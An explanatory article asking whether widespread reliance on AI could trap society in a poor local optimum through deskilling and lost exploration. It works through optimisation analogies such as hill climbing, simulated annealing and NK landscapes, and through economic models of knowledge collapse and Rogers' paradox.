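# Could reliance on AI lock humanity into a poor local optimum?

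## What is the worry?

People who rely on AI may stop practising skills and trying alternatives. Since 2020, some philosophers, economists and computer scientists have argued that if enough people do this, society could settle into a condition that is worse than others it might have reached and hard to leave. The term *local optimum* comes from optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best option among many. It means a position that no small change improves, although a better one exists further away. The best position overall is called the *global optimum*.

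*Reliance* here means regularly letting AI do work that a person would otherwise do or learn to do. As of December 2026, more than a billion people use AI. It writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, and it often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### An example without AI

In February 2014, a 48-hour strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for some or all of its duration, and many commuters had to find another way to work. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used Oyster card data to track travellers before, during and after the strike. Some people kept their new route when the stations reopened. Presumably their old route had been worse, although the better one had been available all along. The effect was stronger where the schematic Underground map distorts distances more, so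 poor information was part of the reason they hadn't switched earlier. In the published version, Larcom and colleagues concluded that the effort of searching was unlikely to be the only reason travellers hadn't found the better route.

Before the strike, these commuters were using the best option they already knew, which is called *exploitation*. They did too little *exploration*, which means giving up some benefit now to try options whose value is unknown and learn whether they are better. Leaving five minutes earlier would not have shown them the other route.

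The worry about AI is stronger than this. A commuter could break the habit by trying a different line one morning, without anyone else's cooperation. Commuters would be trapped if the operator shut every line that lost its passengers, or if people who always took the same train forgot how to read the map. The habit would then destroy the alternatives. This is *lock-in*, a condition that persists after its original cause has gone because the condition itself prevents a return. The competing possibility is *temporary adjustment*, a fall in skill or variety that reverses as people, training and institutions adapt.

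Writers on medicine distinguish *deskilling*, the loss of a skill someone once had, from *never-skilling*, the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work through which people normally learn it. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, uses both terms and adds "mis-skilling" for doctors who absorb an AI system's errors into their own reasoning. The difference between deskilling and never-skilling matters for lock-in because an experienced doctor who has grown rusty has a skill to recover and can still teach, while a cohort that never learned must find teachers elsewhere. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as neglected AI risks, describes deskilling as a gradual process along a spectrum.

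### Four premises

The argument needs four claims. Each needs its own test, because evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

1. Reliance on AI reduces practice or exploration.
2. The loss feeds on itself.
3. A better condition is attainable.
4. No small step by individuals leads there.

The claim about practice is the easiest to check, and its mechanism is simple. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that keeps workers as a backup for an AI system. As the system becomes more reliable, the firm needs human skill less often, and workers also practice it less often. But a measured drop in independent work would only weakly support the worry. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) argues that when groups search for solutions, reduced independence alone establishes neither a net collective loss nor a conflict between private and collective interests. According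 to the same paper, studies that follow people over time are still needed to determine whether the effect outlasts the AI.

Skill loss from AI use would become a lasting decline, rather than a temporary dip, if it reinforced itself. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, describes how this could happen. Someone whose own skill has faded gains more from using AI, so they use it more and lose more skill. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), differences between individuals can weaken this loop, but they may also split people into a highly skilled group and an AI-dependent one.

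Calling a society's position a poor "local optimum" implies that a better one is attainable, and somebody has to say better by what measure. Losing a skill for good isn't enough, because a society could do that and be no worse off. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, tries to make the case for science by giving every scientific framework an "explanatory cost", which counts what it fails to predict, how hard its calculations are and how much it obscures. Science is trapped if no small modification would lower that cost much but a fundamentally different framework would. Researchers can at least examine the first half of that condition. The second half is very hard to show for a framework that nobody has developed yet, and the same difficulty applies to whole societies.

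Finally, individuals must be unable to do what the commuters did and leave on their own. Lambiotte gives one reason, which is that a person who stops using AI while others continue starts with almost no skill, and so looks like a poor example to follow. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) gives another by comparing mass adoption to a prisoner's dilemma, in which adopting AI stays rational for each user while collective results decline.

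### Delay or trap?

Two papers by Balaraju Battu from September 2026 both start from AI that replaces exploration. The damage is reversed in one but may last in the other, depending largely on whether the loss reinforces itself.

Battu (2026), in *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression*, considers an assistant that offers a solution before the user has thought of any. Breadth, B, is the share of the useful strategies for a task that a person has come up with alone, from 0 to 1. Compression, C, measures how tightly the person's thinking clings to the path the assistant supplied. With A for the amount of help, also from 0 to 1:

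dB/dt = ρ(1 − A)(1 − B)

dC/dt = αA(1 − B) − δC

Breadth grows at rate ρ, but only to the extent that the person works without help. Help increases compression with strength α, and more so when breadth is low, because the person then has few alternatives to the assistant's path. Compression fades at rate δ.

Battu compares two learners who get the same total help. One has full help for a period of length L and then works alone for equally long, while the other works alone first. They finish with identical breadth, but the early-help learner's compression is e^((ρ − δ)L) times the other's. Early help therefore leaves more compression exactly when ρ exceeds δ, meaning that people generate alternatives faster than they shake off a ready-made path. With the paper's illustrative values (ρ = 0.35, δ = 0.12, L = 4), the ratio is about 2.5. The variance of the early-help learner's thinking is then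 about 35 per cent of its uncompressed level, compared with 57 per cent for the other learner.

Once the help stops, however, C decays towards zero for both learners. The early-help learner still reaches every stage of recovery, but about 7.7 time units later, a delay nearly twice as long as the help lasted. Battu states explicitly that this is slow recovery, with no second resting point where a learner could get stuck. Compression can also be useful, since in an emergency people want to converge quickly on a proven procedure. Battu proposes an experiment to test the mechanism. Participants would work out the causes at play in a small artificial system, with the same help either early or late, and then face new problems alone. If the two groups then explored equally well, the mechanism would fail for that kind of task.

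Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, builds in the missing feedback, and comes closer than any other single paper to stating all four premises. The quantity at stake is adaptive capacity, z, the ability to cope when familiar routines stop working. Exploration, s, builds it and routine erodes it:

dz/dt = ηs·z^γ·(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z, with γ > 1

Here η is the rate of rebuilding and ρ is the rate of decay. If the exponent γ is above 1, people with little capacity left rebuild it disproportionately slowly, because they lack mentors, routines and prior knowledge. Below some threshold, capacity decays faster than it is rebuilt and slides towards zero, even after AI use has returned to its old level. With γ between 0 and 1, capacity would recover smoothly instead. The trap therefore depends on assuming that γ is above 1, and whether relearning is that hard is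 an empirical question.

The paper's own example is less alarming than its abstract. AI use runs from 0 to 1, and the high-capacity state disappears above 0.58. Putting the example's numbers into the equation shows that if people then give up AI completely, capacity recovers as long as more than about 5 per cent of the maximum is left. If they only cut back to 0.5, about 29 per cent must be left. Battu chose the example's numbers for illustration and did not fit them to data.

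The model separately assumes that better routines lie behind barriers, such as the cost of retraining, and that the chance of crossing one falls exponentially as capacity (z) declines. Halving z turns a 1-in-100 chance into roughly 1 in 10,000. It also assumes that users benefit from AI's productivity gains now but don't take full account of the future value of exploration to others, so they adopt more AI than would be best collectively. The model's conclusions reverse if AI adds to exploration, for instance by asking for the user's own diagnosis before offering one.

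### Why good tools are enough

The worry applies even if AI is not hostile and gives good advice. Deskilling and never-skilling can happen when the AI's answers are right, although mis-skilling requires wrong ones. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) takes this argument furthest, with a model in which accurate personal advice helps each user now but depletes the knowledge that everyone shares. This can happen without users being foolish or lazy, because they put in less effort when they can decide well without it.

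Job loss is a separate issue from deskilling. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* lists both as costs of earlier technologies, but either can easily happen without the other. For example, the backup worker in *Managing the Human Fallback* loses the skill while still employed, and a translator may stay skilled for years after losing their job.

The worry also differs from the fear that AI will seize power. Liu (2026) draws this contrast in the title of a student essay, *AI's Catastrophic Risk Isn't Rogue Machines, It's Cognitive Surrender*. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a more similar worry. It predicts a slow and irrevocable decline of human autonomy, with a tipping point after which relying on human decisions no longer makes sense. It follows the "gradual disempowerment" thesis, on which people lose influence step by step without any takeover. Lock-in to a poor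 local optimum requires less than that, because people could keep every vote and office and still lack the ability, or the inclination, to find out that something better was available.

### Who has made the argument, and who doubts it

People have long worried about handing thought over to tools. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) cite Nicholas Carr's 2008 article "Is Google making us stupid?" as a well-known example and note that the same worry recurs across many technologies. The idea that AI could leave a society searching too little is more recent. In *The societal and ethical relevance of computational creativity*, Loi, Viganó and van der Plas (2020) observe that evolution, markets and personal experiments in living are all wasteful, and that this waste makes discovery possible. Most start-ups fail, for example, but consumers benefit from the few that don't. They argue that a society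 that leaves its decisions to risk-averse systems with narrow goals would lack the "exploration power" of one that runs on individual judgement. Fewer decision-makers would mean more uniform decisions, and the systems would then learn from data that their own advice had made more uniform, "leaving many possible regions of the search space unexplored".

That was before ChatGPT, when the systems were mostly predictors and recommenders. Loi and colleagues described the loss of variety and a feedback loop through the data, but said little about skills, which got more attention later. In *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (2025), the philosopher Avigail Ferdman coined the term "capacity-hostile environments" for settings in which AI hinders people from developing their abilities. The economists' model of shared knowledge followed in February 2026. In April, a group of computer scientists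 described deskilling as a failure of alignment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), since systems built to give immediate help may undermine what their users can do in the long run. The models by Battu and Lambiotte date from that autumn.

The opposing view is that people adapt and that AI lets them try more things. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a reply to Acemoglu and colleagues, cites a long record of similar alarms. It also objects that the predicted collapse depends on the effort elasticity, the percentage by which learning effort changes when its reward changes by one per cent, and that nobody has measured it. The most often cited precedent is the school calculator. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), the fears of the 1960s proved unfounded because schools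 protected the core skills and moved on to harder reasoning. The article also reports doubts about the comparison, because AI now extends to judgement and interpretation, which calculators never did.

There are other reasons to think AI adds to exploration. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) describes an earlier creative-writing experiment by Shiiku and colleagues (2025), in which mixed groups of people and AI agents started with lower performance but gradually improved, reaching a balance between performance and diversity. Mabrok fears that AI could become a "lock-in amplifier" for science, but also thinks it may be the best means of escape. An AI system has no career to protect and no years of training in one method to give up, and it can check forgotten techniques against current problems far more thoroughly than any scientist could.

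## How does a search get stuck, and do societies search that way?

A climber starts at the left end of a row of eight positions with heights 2, 4, 6, 5, 3, 7, 9 and 8. The climber sees only the neighbouring positions and moves only to a higher one, a method called *hill climbing*. The climber goes from 2 to 4 to 6 and stops there, because both neighbouring positions are lower. Every move was an improvement, but the climber never reaches the 9, four positions further on, because that would require going down first.

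The result depends on where the climber starts and how long each step is. Climbers who always take the steepest way up end at 6 from any of the four positions on the left, and at 9 from any of the four on the right. A climber who could jump three positions would go straight from 6 to 7 and then walk up to 9. So 6 is a local optimum only for someone who moves one position at a time, and anyone who says that a society is in a local optimum needs to explain what counts as a small step.

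### Going down in order to go up

One standard remedy is to let the climber sometimes move downhill. In *simulated annealing*, the algorithm picks a neighbouring position at random and always moves there if it is higher. If it is lower by d, the algorithm moves there with probability exp(−d/T), where T is the "temperature". The name comes from metallurgy, where annealing means heating a metal and cooling it slowly.

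To cross from 6, the climber must accept a drop of 1 (to 5) and then a drop of 2 (to 3). At T = 2, the probability of accepting the first drop is 0.61 and the second 0.37, so the probability of accepting both is about 0.22. At T = 0.5, that falls to 0.0025. These figures don't account for the choice of direction, and a climber at 5 may well turn back.

Too much heat can make the search worse. To go back from 9, the climber must accept drops of 2 and 4. The probability of accepting both is 0.05 at T = 2. At T = 10 it is 0.55, compared with 0.74 for the outward trip, so the climber leaves the best position almost as readily as it reaches it. The algorithm therefore starts hot and cools slowly. If it cools too fast, the climber gets stuck on whichever hill is nearest.

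### Why some landscapes have many peaks

In the late 1980s the biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed the *NK model*, which generates landscapes with as many peaks as one likes. A position is a list of N yes-or-no choices, and a step changes one of them. Each choice adds a random amount to the position's height, and that amount depends on the choice itself and on K others.

With K = 0, the climber can settle each choice separately. There is one peak, and hill climbing finds it, as *Where are Bottlenecks in NK Fitness Landscapes?* (2007) explains. With K = N − 1, changing any choice reshuffles every contribution, so the heights of neighbouring positions are unrelated. A position is a peak if it is higher than all N of its neighbours, and the chance of that is 1 in N + 1. With 16 choices, that gives about 3,900 peaks among 65,536 positions.

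*Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes* (2016) describes an intermediate landscape with N = 16, K = 5 and 296 peaks. The other 295 peaks average 81 per cent of the height of the highest, while the average over all positions is 60 per cent. A typical peak therefore gives about half of the possible gain over a random position. If K grows along with N, peaks sink towards the average height, an effect that Kauffman called the "complexity catastrophe". According to *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, large systems avoid it only if K stays small.

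Social arrangements surely have a K above zero. Suppose a hospital wants its junior doctors to learn to diagnose without AI. It needs slower clinics, supervisors with time to spare, and an exam that tests the skill. Making only one of these changes could leave the hospital worse off, even if making all three would be an improvement.

### Why groups settle too early

Having many climbers should help a group search, but they also watch each other. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, explained why organisations tend to explore too little. Exploiting known methods brings returns sooner and more reliably than exploring new ones, and the benefits go to people closer to the work. Practice then increases the returns from the familiar method. An organisation can become so good at an inferior method that a superior one it has hardly tried never seems worthwhile.

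In March's main model, 50 people and their organisation hold beliefs about 30 yes-or-no facts. The organisation's beliefs are called its "code". People adopt the code's beliefs at some rate, and the organisation updates the code from the beliefs of people who are right about more of the facts than the code is. Eventually everyone agrees and the beliefs stop changing, whether or not they are true. People end up knowing more if they adopt the code slowly, because the code can improve only while some people still differ from it. A mixture of fast and slow learners does better than a uniform group with the same average speed. The fast learners benefit from the slow ones, but not the other way round, and March saw no obvious reason why anyone would choose to be slow.

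A language model trained on people's writing, and then consulted by the same people, is in much the same position as the code in March's model. Quick adoption would improve what each person knows now but remove the disagreement that the next language model could have learned from. The resemblance is limited because nobody in March's model observes reality and all improvement comes from copying, whereas a doctor who follows bad advice can see that the patient is getting worse.

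March also considered how computers might affect competitions that only the best performer wins. A higher average always helps against a single rival, but the spread of possible results matters more as the number of rivals grows. March expected the extra data and analysis from computers to improve reliability faster than average performance. An organisation that used them would be less likely to finish last, but perhaps also less likely to finish first. This matters for discovery, where one exceptional result can be worth more than many solid ones.

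Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated groups searching rugged landscapes. Groups in which people saw only their neighbours' solutions did better in the long run than groups in which everyone saw everyone else's. In the example with eight positions, suppose one climber is on 6 and another is in the valley at 3. If the climber in the valley sees the 6 at once, they copy it and both stay there. If they see it later, they have time to walk up to 7. The first climber then copies that, and both reach 9.

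Experiments with people have given mixed results. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) reports that Mason and Watts found the opposite of what was predicted: better-connected groups earned more even on complex landscapes. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* shows that either result can arise, depending on the rule people use to learn from others. For *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (2020), Brackbill and Centola ran 16 competitions among data scientists, who adopted only solutions better than their own. Groups in less efficient networks consistently found better answers. Tight connection therefore seems to do harm mainly when people drop their own attempt as soon as they see something better. Asking an AI system before making an attempt would be an extreme case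 of this.

In *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, Almirall and Tucci (2026) also find that the rule for copying matters. They simulated 100 firms on NK landscapes with 48 choices. Each firm improved on its own until it got stuck, and only then looked to others. The model's measure of diversity fell by 0.140 when firms copied their best visible peer, but by only 0.060 when they drew on a shared catalogue of practices and first checked how each would work for them. The two arrangements differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from checking. Almirall and Tucci add that generative AI illustrates their model but does not test it. Still, the result is evidence against the view that a common source must make everyone alike.

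### What the terms would mean in a society

| Term | In a society | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The skills, methods and institutions in use | Which ones people use, and how similar they are |
| Height | How good that arrangement is, on some chosen measure | It may raise the present arrangement more than the alternatives |
| Step | A change that one person, firm or school can make alone | Some large changes become cheap, while others need skills that people have lost |
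| Temperature | Willingness and ability to put up with worse results for a while | It falls if a good answer is always at hand, and rises if AI makes failed trials cheap |

The row on temperature is closest to the worry about lost skills. Adaptive capacity plays the role of temperature in Battu's model, and halving either one squares the chance of crossing. For the climber on 6, lowering T from 2 to 1 cuts that chance from 0.22 to 0.05. A programmer sets the temperature in simulated annealing, but in Battu's model people reduce their own adaptive capacity by relying on AI.

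### Many searchers and no agreed height

A society has many climbers, which is a strong reason to doubt the analogy. A climber who starts at random on one of the eight positions has an even chance of reaching 9. The chance that ten independent climbers all miss it is only 1 in 1,024, and one success is enough if the others can copy it. Even if AI use made six of the ten start in the same wrong place, the chance that the other four all miss would be only 1 in 16.

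Those odds assume that half of the starting points are good. If only one in a thousand were, a thousand independent climbers would still all miss the best position 37 per cent of the time, and any loss of independence would raise that chance. Others must also recognise the success. As Lambiotte pointed out, the first people to give up AI may look like poor examples to follow.

Societies also have no agreed measure of height. March noted that what is good for one part of an organisation may be bad for another, and what is good in the short run may be bad in the long run. A country with higher output and weaker skills stands higher on one measure and lower on another, and an algorithm can't determine which measure is right. This makes it harder to claim that a society is stuck, but it also makes getting stuck less likely. People who value different things will keep trying changes that everyone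 else considers worse, so disagreement has some of the same effect as temperature in simulated annealing.

### A landscape that moves

The heights change as technology, climate and tastes change. Almirall and Tucci tested this by redrawing the payoffs halfway through their simulation. After a complete redraw, 98 to 100 per cent of firms were no longer on a peak and could find nearby improvements again. On average this helped industries whose firms had started out alike and hurt diverse industries, which had more useful shared knowledge to lose. The diverse industries still finished ahead, and even after a complete redraw they did better than uniform industries that had not been disrupted.

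So a changing world can free a stuck society without anyone planning it, but only if people notice the change. In the same simulation, fewer than one in twelve of the catalogue's practices lost support after a complete redraw, even though the payoffs that had made them popular no longer existed.

The outcome was worse when March gave each fact a 2 per cent chance of flipping in every period. A group that had already reached agreement never updated its beliefs, and their accuracy fell to the level of chance. Replacing about a tenth of the people in each period prevented this. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, and helped only because they were different. March warned that turnover would help much less if the recruits already resembled the code. A generation that had learned everything from the same AI systems would already resemble it.

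AI systems might notice this instead. Work cited in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* found that reasoning models explored much as people do while conditions were stable, but fell short when conditions changed. According to the paper, such findings differ a lot between generations of models.

### Are there any peaks to get stuck on?

A more basic objection comes from machine learning. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that pictures of hills in one or two dimensions are misleading. A peak on a line needs only two lower neighbours, but with many dimensions the ground must fall away in every one. If a fair coin toss decided whether it did so in each dimension, a peak would occur about once in a thousand cases with ten dimensions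 and once in a quadrillion with fifty. Most places where progress seems to stop would be *saddle points*, which, like mountain passes, have higher ground in some directions and lower ground in others.

Dauphin and colleagues cite results from statistical physics that support the same conclusion, even though real dimensions are not independent coin tosses. For random smooth functions, poor local optima become exponentially rare as dimensions are added, and the local optima that remain are nearly as good as the global optimum. However, saddle points often lie on wide plateaus, which slow a search so much that it appears to be trapped in a local optimum. In one of the paper's experiments, ordinary training of a network with seven hidden layers stalled at an error of 1.0. A method designed to leave saddle points then reduced the same network's error to 0.57, below the previous best of 0.69.

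A society has an enormous number of dimensions. If the argument carries over to societies, what looks like lock-in could be a plateau, with a way up that people are slow to find. The outcome would then be closer to a temporary adjustment, though it might last a very long time.

NK landscapes also have many dimensions, but they behave quite differently. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues, 2017) finds that the number of peaks grows exponentially with the number of choices. It also finds that, for a large class of interaction patterns, the chance that any path leads uphill all the way across the landscape shrinks exponentially. Peaks can be very numerous even if they are a tiny share of all positions. The saddle-point argument applies to smooth functions, where everything can change by a little, whereas the NK model applies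 to yes-or-no choices that interact. Societies face both kinds of change. A school can add ten minutes of unaided practice a week, but abolishing an exam is a yes-or-no choice.

Biologists can measure some real landscapes, though nobody has a comparable map for skills and institutions. Even in the measured landscapes, some high peaks are much easier to reach than others. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor* covers 15,673 variants of a stretch of DNA to which a bacterial protein binds. Some of the high peaks could be reached by uphill steps from only one variant, and others from as many as 52.5 per cent of the variants.

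Lost skills weaken the saddle-point argument in another way, because a way up helps only people who can still take it. Suppose the only change that would improve a process is for engineers to redesign it from first principles, and no engineer can do that any longer. The saddle point has then become a peak for that society, although the landscape has not changed. Reliance on AI could in this way create a local optimum where there was none. It could also remove one, if AI could do the redesign.

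### Is science in a local optimum?

Mabrok claims that science works like gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly taking small steps in the direction that reduces error fastest. Researchers take the next problem that looks solvable, and several forces keep them working within the same approach. People find linear and visual ideas easier to think with. Calculus suits smooth quantities and handles others badly. Reviewers judge new methods by the standards of the old ones. Wars and great powers have also determined which theories spread.

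The best example of a field getting stuck is the theory of how wings produce lift. The standard account, attributed to Martin Kutta in 1910, requires a wing with a single sharp trailing edge. In 2022 Haithem Taha and Cody Gonzalez instead derived lift from a nineteenth-century principle of mechanics. Their theory also covers wings without such an edge, and yields Kutta's rule as a special case. The pioneers of flight could have found it with the tools they had, so a better option can go unused for a century. But the example is also evidence against a permanent trap, because a small research group found the way out by reading old mechanics. Mabrok mentions that Taha spent years on this reading without publishing anything from it, much as a search may have to accept worse results for a while to leave a local optimum.

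Statistical significance testing looks more like a real trap. Journals and reviewers expect it and textbooks teach it, so a researcher who switches to another method while others don't faces a disadvantage that would largely disappear if everyone switched together.

One of the four objections Mabrok considers is that science clearly does escape local optima, as it did with relativity and quantum mechanics. Mabrok replies that such revolutions are too rare and keep most of the old mathematics, but gives no benchmark for how many there should have been. Another objection is that data leave little room for alternative theories. Mabrok reasonably answers that two theories can make the same predictions but differ greatly in how far they can be extended, as Newton's and Lagrange's versions of mechanics do. However, physicists use both versions, so this example doesn't suggest that they are trapped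 in one.

The third objection is that the best framework might be beyond human understanding. Mabrok replies that computers and training keep expanding what people can understand. The last objection relies on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no search method beats all others when averaged over every possible landscape. Mabrok is right that nature is far more regular than the average landscape, so some methods must be better than others, but it doesn't follow that science is using a worse one.

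The paper measures nothing. It selects cases in which a neglected alternative looks good and doesn't count the frameworks that deserved to be abandoned. Some of its cases also depend on the idea that a problem such as turbulence is hard because scientists describe it in the wrong mathematical language. A solution in the existing language would be evidence against that idea.

Mabrok's discussion of AI starts with a "bootstrap paradox". AI systems learn from a record written by scientists on the present hill, so it is unclear how the systems could point to another one. But the record also contains abandoned theories and unexplained failures, and the failures show where the present framework breaks down. AI could also develop physics or chemistry from different starting assumptions, which would be like placing new climbers elsewhere on the landscape. It is less clear that AI escapes the biases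 that keep scientists in place. It may have no career to protect, but a system trained on what reviewers accepted may well have learned their preferences.

The opposite danger is that AI improves the current position and so makes it harder to leave. Suppose it raises the 6 in the row of eight positions to an 8. The climber now has to accept drops of 3 and 2 to get across, and at T = 2 the chance of accepting both falls from 0.22 to 0.08. Science would be better off than before but less likely to reach the 9. If AI raised the 6 to a 10, there would be no trap, because the climber would already be at the best position. Mabrok says that most current AI work in science speeds up existing methods, but we can't tell from that alone which of these is happening.

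### How far the analogy goes

In search models, people who accept only improvements can end up well short of the best position without making a bad decision, and copying each other can make this more likely. The models can also help us decide what to look for in a real society, such as how many people still search independently and how long they can continue with worse results.

They can't show that any actual society is on a low peak. They also lack the second of the four premises, that the loss feeds on itself. The climber on 6 can climb as well after a thousand rounds as after one, and the path to 9 doesn't change. AI could lock a society in only if relying on it reduced the knowledge or ability people need to leave the low peak.

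## Can sensible individual use of AI run down shared knowledge?

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that an easier way of learning can spread through a population without making people better off on average. In his model, the best way to act changes from time to time. People can work it out for themselves, which takes effort, or effortlessly copy someone from the previous generation. Copying works only if that person was right and the best way to act hasn't changed since.

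Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, applies this to people who can ask an AI model trained on what people write. In Le's example, finding something out for yourself uses up 0.3 of the value of a right answer, so it always leaves 0.7. In each generation, 5 per cent of the facts change. While nearly everyone finds things out for themselves, someone who copies from the model is right 95 per cent of the time and uses up nothing, so copying spreads. As it spreads, more answers are copies of copies, and many are out of date. Copying stops spreading when copiers are right only 70 per cent of the time. By then about 12 per cent of people still find things out for themselves, and everyone gets 0.7 on average, the same as before anyone could copy, a result known as *Rogers' paradox*.

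In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) simulated 1,000 people who could learn alone, copy each other or copy an AI. Using the AI carried no penalty, and after every round it was updated to match the population average. In the long run, about 58 per cent of people knew the right behaviour, the same share as when they could only learn alone. Raising the penalty for copying people, which made the AI relatively more attractive, did not change this share. The share also stayed the same under a rule that shut off the AI whenever people could expect to do better alone, although they then used it much less.

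The average did rise when people learned for themselves after a copied answer had failed. If the AI is right 58 per cent of the time and a person working alone succeeds 63 per cent of the time, someone who tries the AI first and works alone only when it fails will succeed about 84 per cent of the time. Unlike people who only copy, these people also supply new knowledge exactly where the AI is wrong, and the AI can then learn it from them. An AI that learned directly from the world also raised the average if it usually succeeded, but one that was often mistaken could lower it, especially if people didn't check.

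You can fall back on your own work only if you notice that an answer has failed. Le models the effort of checking as a deduction from the payoff and finds that checking is worthwhile in the example if the deduction is less than 0.21. With a deduction of 0.05, the average payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.93. Le hasn't tested this with real users. The strict paradox also requires learning to take the same effort for everyone. When Le lets that effort vary between people from 0 to 0.6, the average payoff with AI is 0.84, and the gains go to people who find learning hardest.

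In Rogers' paradox, the decline in shared knowledge stops by itself, so it isn't a trap. As fewer people find things out for themselves, copied knowledge gets worse, and finding things out becomes worthwhile again. Shared knowledge could run down much further if losing some of it made people less willing to learn, as happens in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues.

### A model of knowledge collapse

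In this model, a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. A doctor needs *general knowledge* of how a disease works, which is useful to every doctor, and *context-specific knowledge* of the patient. Working through a difficult case teaches the doctor something about both, but the AI gives advice only about the patient.

The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of a person's errors. An estimate counts as correct if it is within one unit of the truth. The chance of that, G, is 68 per cent at a precision of 1 and 95 per cent at a precision of 4. If X is the precision of general knowledge and Y the precision of knowledge about the case, a person's expected payoff is

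U = a·G(X) + b·G(X)·G(Y) − e^α/α

The weights a and b add up to 1. The last term is the burden of effort, e, and because α is above 1, each extra bit of effort adds more burden than the one before. There is no term for G(Y) alone because, in the model, knowing the patient is worthless to someone who doesn't understand the disease.

Effort and AI accuracy both add to Y. More effort brings little benefit if accurate advice has already made Y high. It also brings little if X is low, because G(X) multiplies the benefit of knowing the case. People therefore have more reason to make an effort when general knowledge is high, and less when AI is accurate.

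Effort also adds to the general knowledge of the whole group. Each person's contribution is too small to affect their own results, so they don't take it into account. This is a *learning externality*, a benefit to others that people ignore when they decide how much to learn. The group's stock of general knowledge then changes as follows:

X(next) = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + E))

E is what the group's effort adds, and Σ² measures how far the world drifts between periods, for example because new diseases and treatments appear. Suppose Σ² is 0.25. A stock of 2 plus contributions of 2 makes 4, and the drift brings it back down to 2. This is a *steady state*, meaning the stock is the same from one period to the next. If contributions fell permanently to 1, the stock would settle at about 1.56, so halving contributions would reduce the stock of knowledge by less than a quarter.

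But contributions wouldn't stay at 1, because a smaller stock makes effort less rewarding. How much further they fall depends on the effort elasticity, which measures how strongly effort responds to its reward and equals 1/(α − 1) in the model. Effort is proportional to the reward raised to the power of this elasticity. If the reward falls by 10 per cent, effort falls by about 19 per cent at an elasticity of 2 (0.9² = 0.81) and by about 41 per cent at an elasticity of 5 (0.9⁵ = 0.59).

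### Why an elasticity of 4 matters

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the model behaves differently on either side of an elasticity of 4. The reason is clearest when little general knowledge is left. Halving the stock then cuts the reward for effort by about 29 per cent, because G(X) is roughly proportional to the square root of X. It also cuts the contributions needed to maintain the stock by 75 per cent, because those are roughly proportional to the square of X. At an elasticity of 2, effort falls by 50 per cent, so the remaining effort is more than enough to maintain the stock, which grows again. At an elasticity of 5, effort falls by 82 per cent, so the remaining effort is too little and the stock keeps shrinking. At an elasticity of 4, effort falls by 75 per cent, the same as the contributions needed.

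Below 4, there is no trap. More accurate AI still lowers the stock, which approaches zero as accuracy increases without limit. But the decline is gradual and would reverse if the AI became less accurate again.

Above 4, the model can have *bistability*, which means that two steady states are stable under the same conditions, one where people know a lot and one where general knowledge has vanished. Which one a society reaches depends on whether its stock of general knowledge starts above or below a threshold. More accurate AI lowers the high-knowledge state and raises the threshold until they meet, and beyond that point the only stable outcome is the collapse of general knowledge.

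The table shows the results of the model's equations for simple numbers. Drift is again 0.25, both societies start with a stock of 2, and a person's own effort adds little to what they know about their case. "Cut in reward" means the direct effect of AI on the reward for effort, before any change in the stock.

| Cut in reward | Long-run stock, elasticity 2 | Long-run stock, elasticity 5 |
|---|---|---|
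| None | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 1.83 | 1.33 |
| 16% | 1.72 | 0.72 |
| 17% | 1.71 | 0 |

An AI that raised how often people judge their own case correctly from 68 per cent, without help, to 73 per cent would be enough to cause a cut of 17 per cent. The society with an elasticity of 2 would lose about 15 per cent of its general knowledge, and the other would eventually lose all of it. These numbers are only an illustration. Even at an elasticity of 5, a society that started with a stock of 3 could take a cut of up to about a third without eventually losing all its general knowledge.

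The same example suggests that the trap is hard to fall into permanently. If the society with an elasticity of 5 gave up AI completely, its stock would recover from any level above about 0.03, less than 2 per cent of where it started. Below that level, even a complete ban would not restore it. This is *hysteresis*, where reversing the cause of a change doesn't undo the change. People would have plenty of time to notice the decline, provided that they could still learn as well as before, as the model assumes.

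### Better advice, worse results

More accurate AI advice can improve decisions at first, because the benefit in each case outweighs the loss of general knowledge. This eventually reverses, because advice that is already accurate has little room to improve, and losing more general knowledge does more damage when less of it is left. Under a mild condition on how much people initially know about their own case, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that long-run welfare has a single peak as AI accuracy increases, possibly at no AI at all, and declines beyond it.

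Each person gains from the advice they receive, and the loss falls mainly on people who come later and inherit less general knowledge.

The best level of accuracy can also be close to the level at which the high-knowledge state disappears. With an elasticity of 5 and very large groups, it is about 83 per cent of that level. A regulator aiming for it would need to know the model's parameters well, and at present nobody does.

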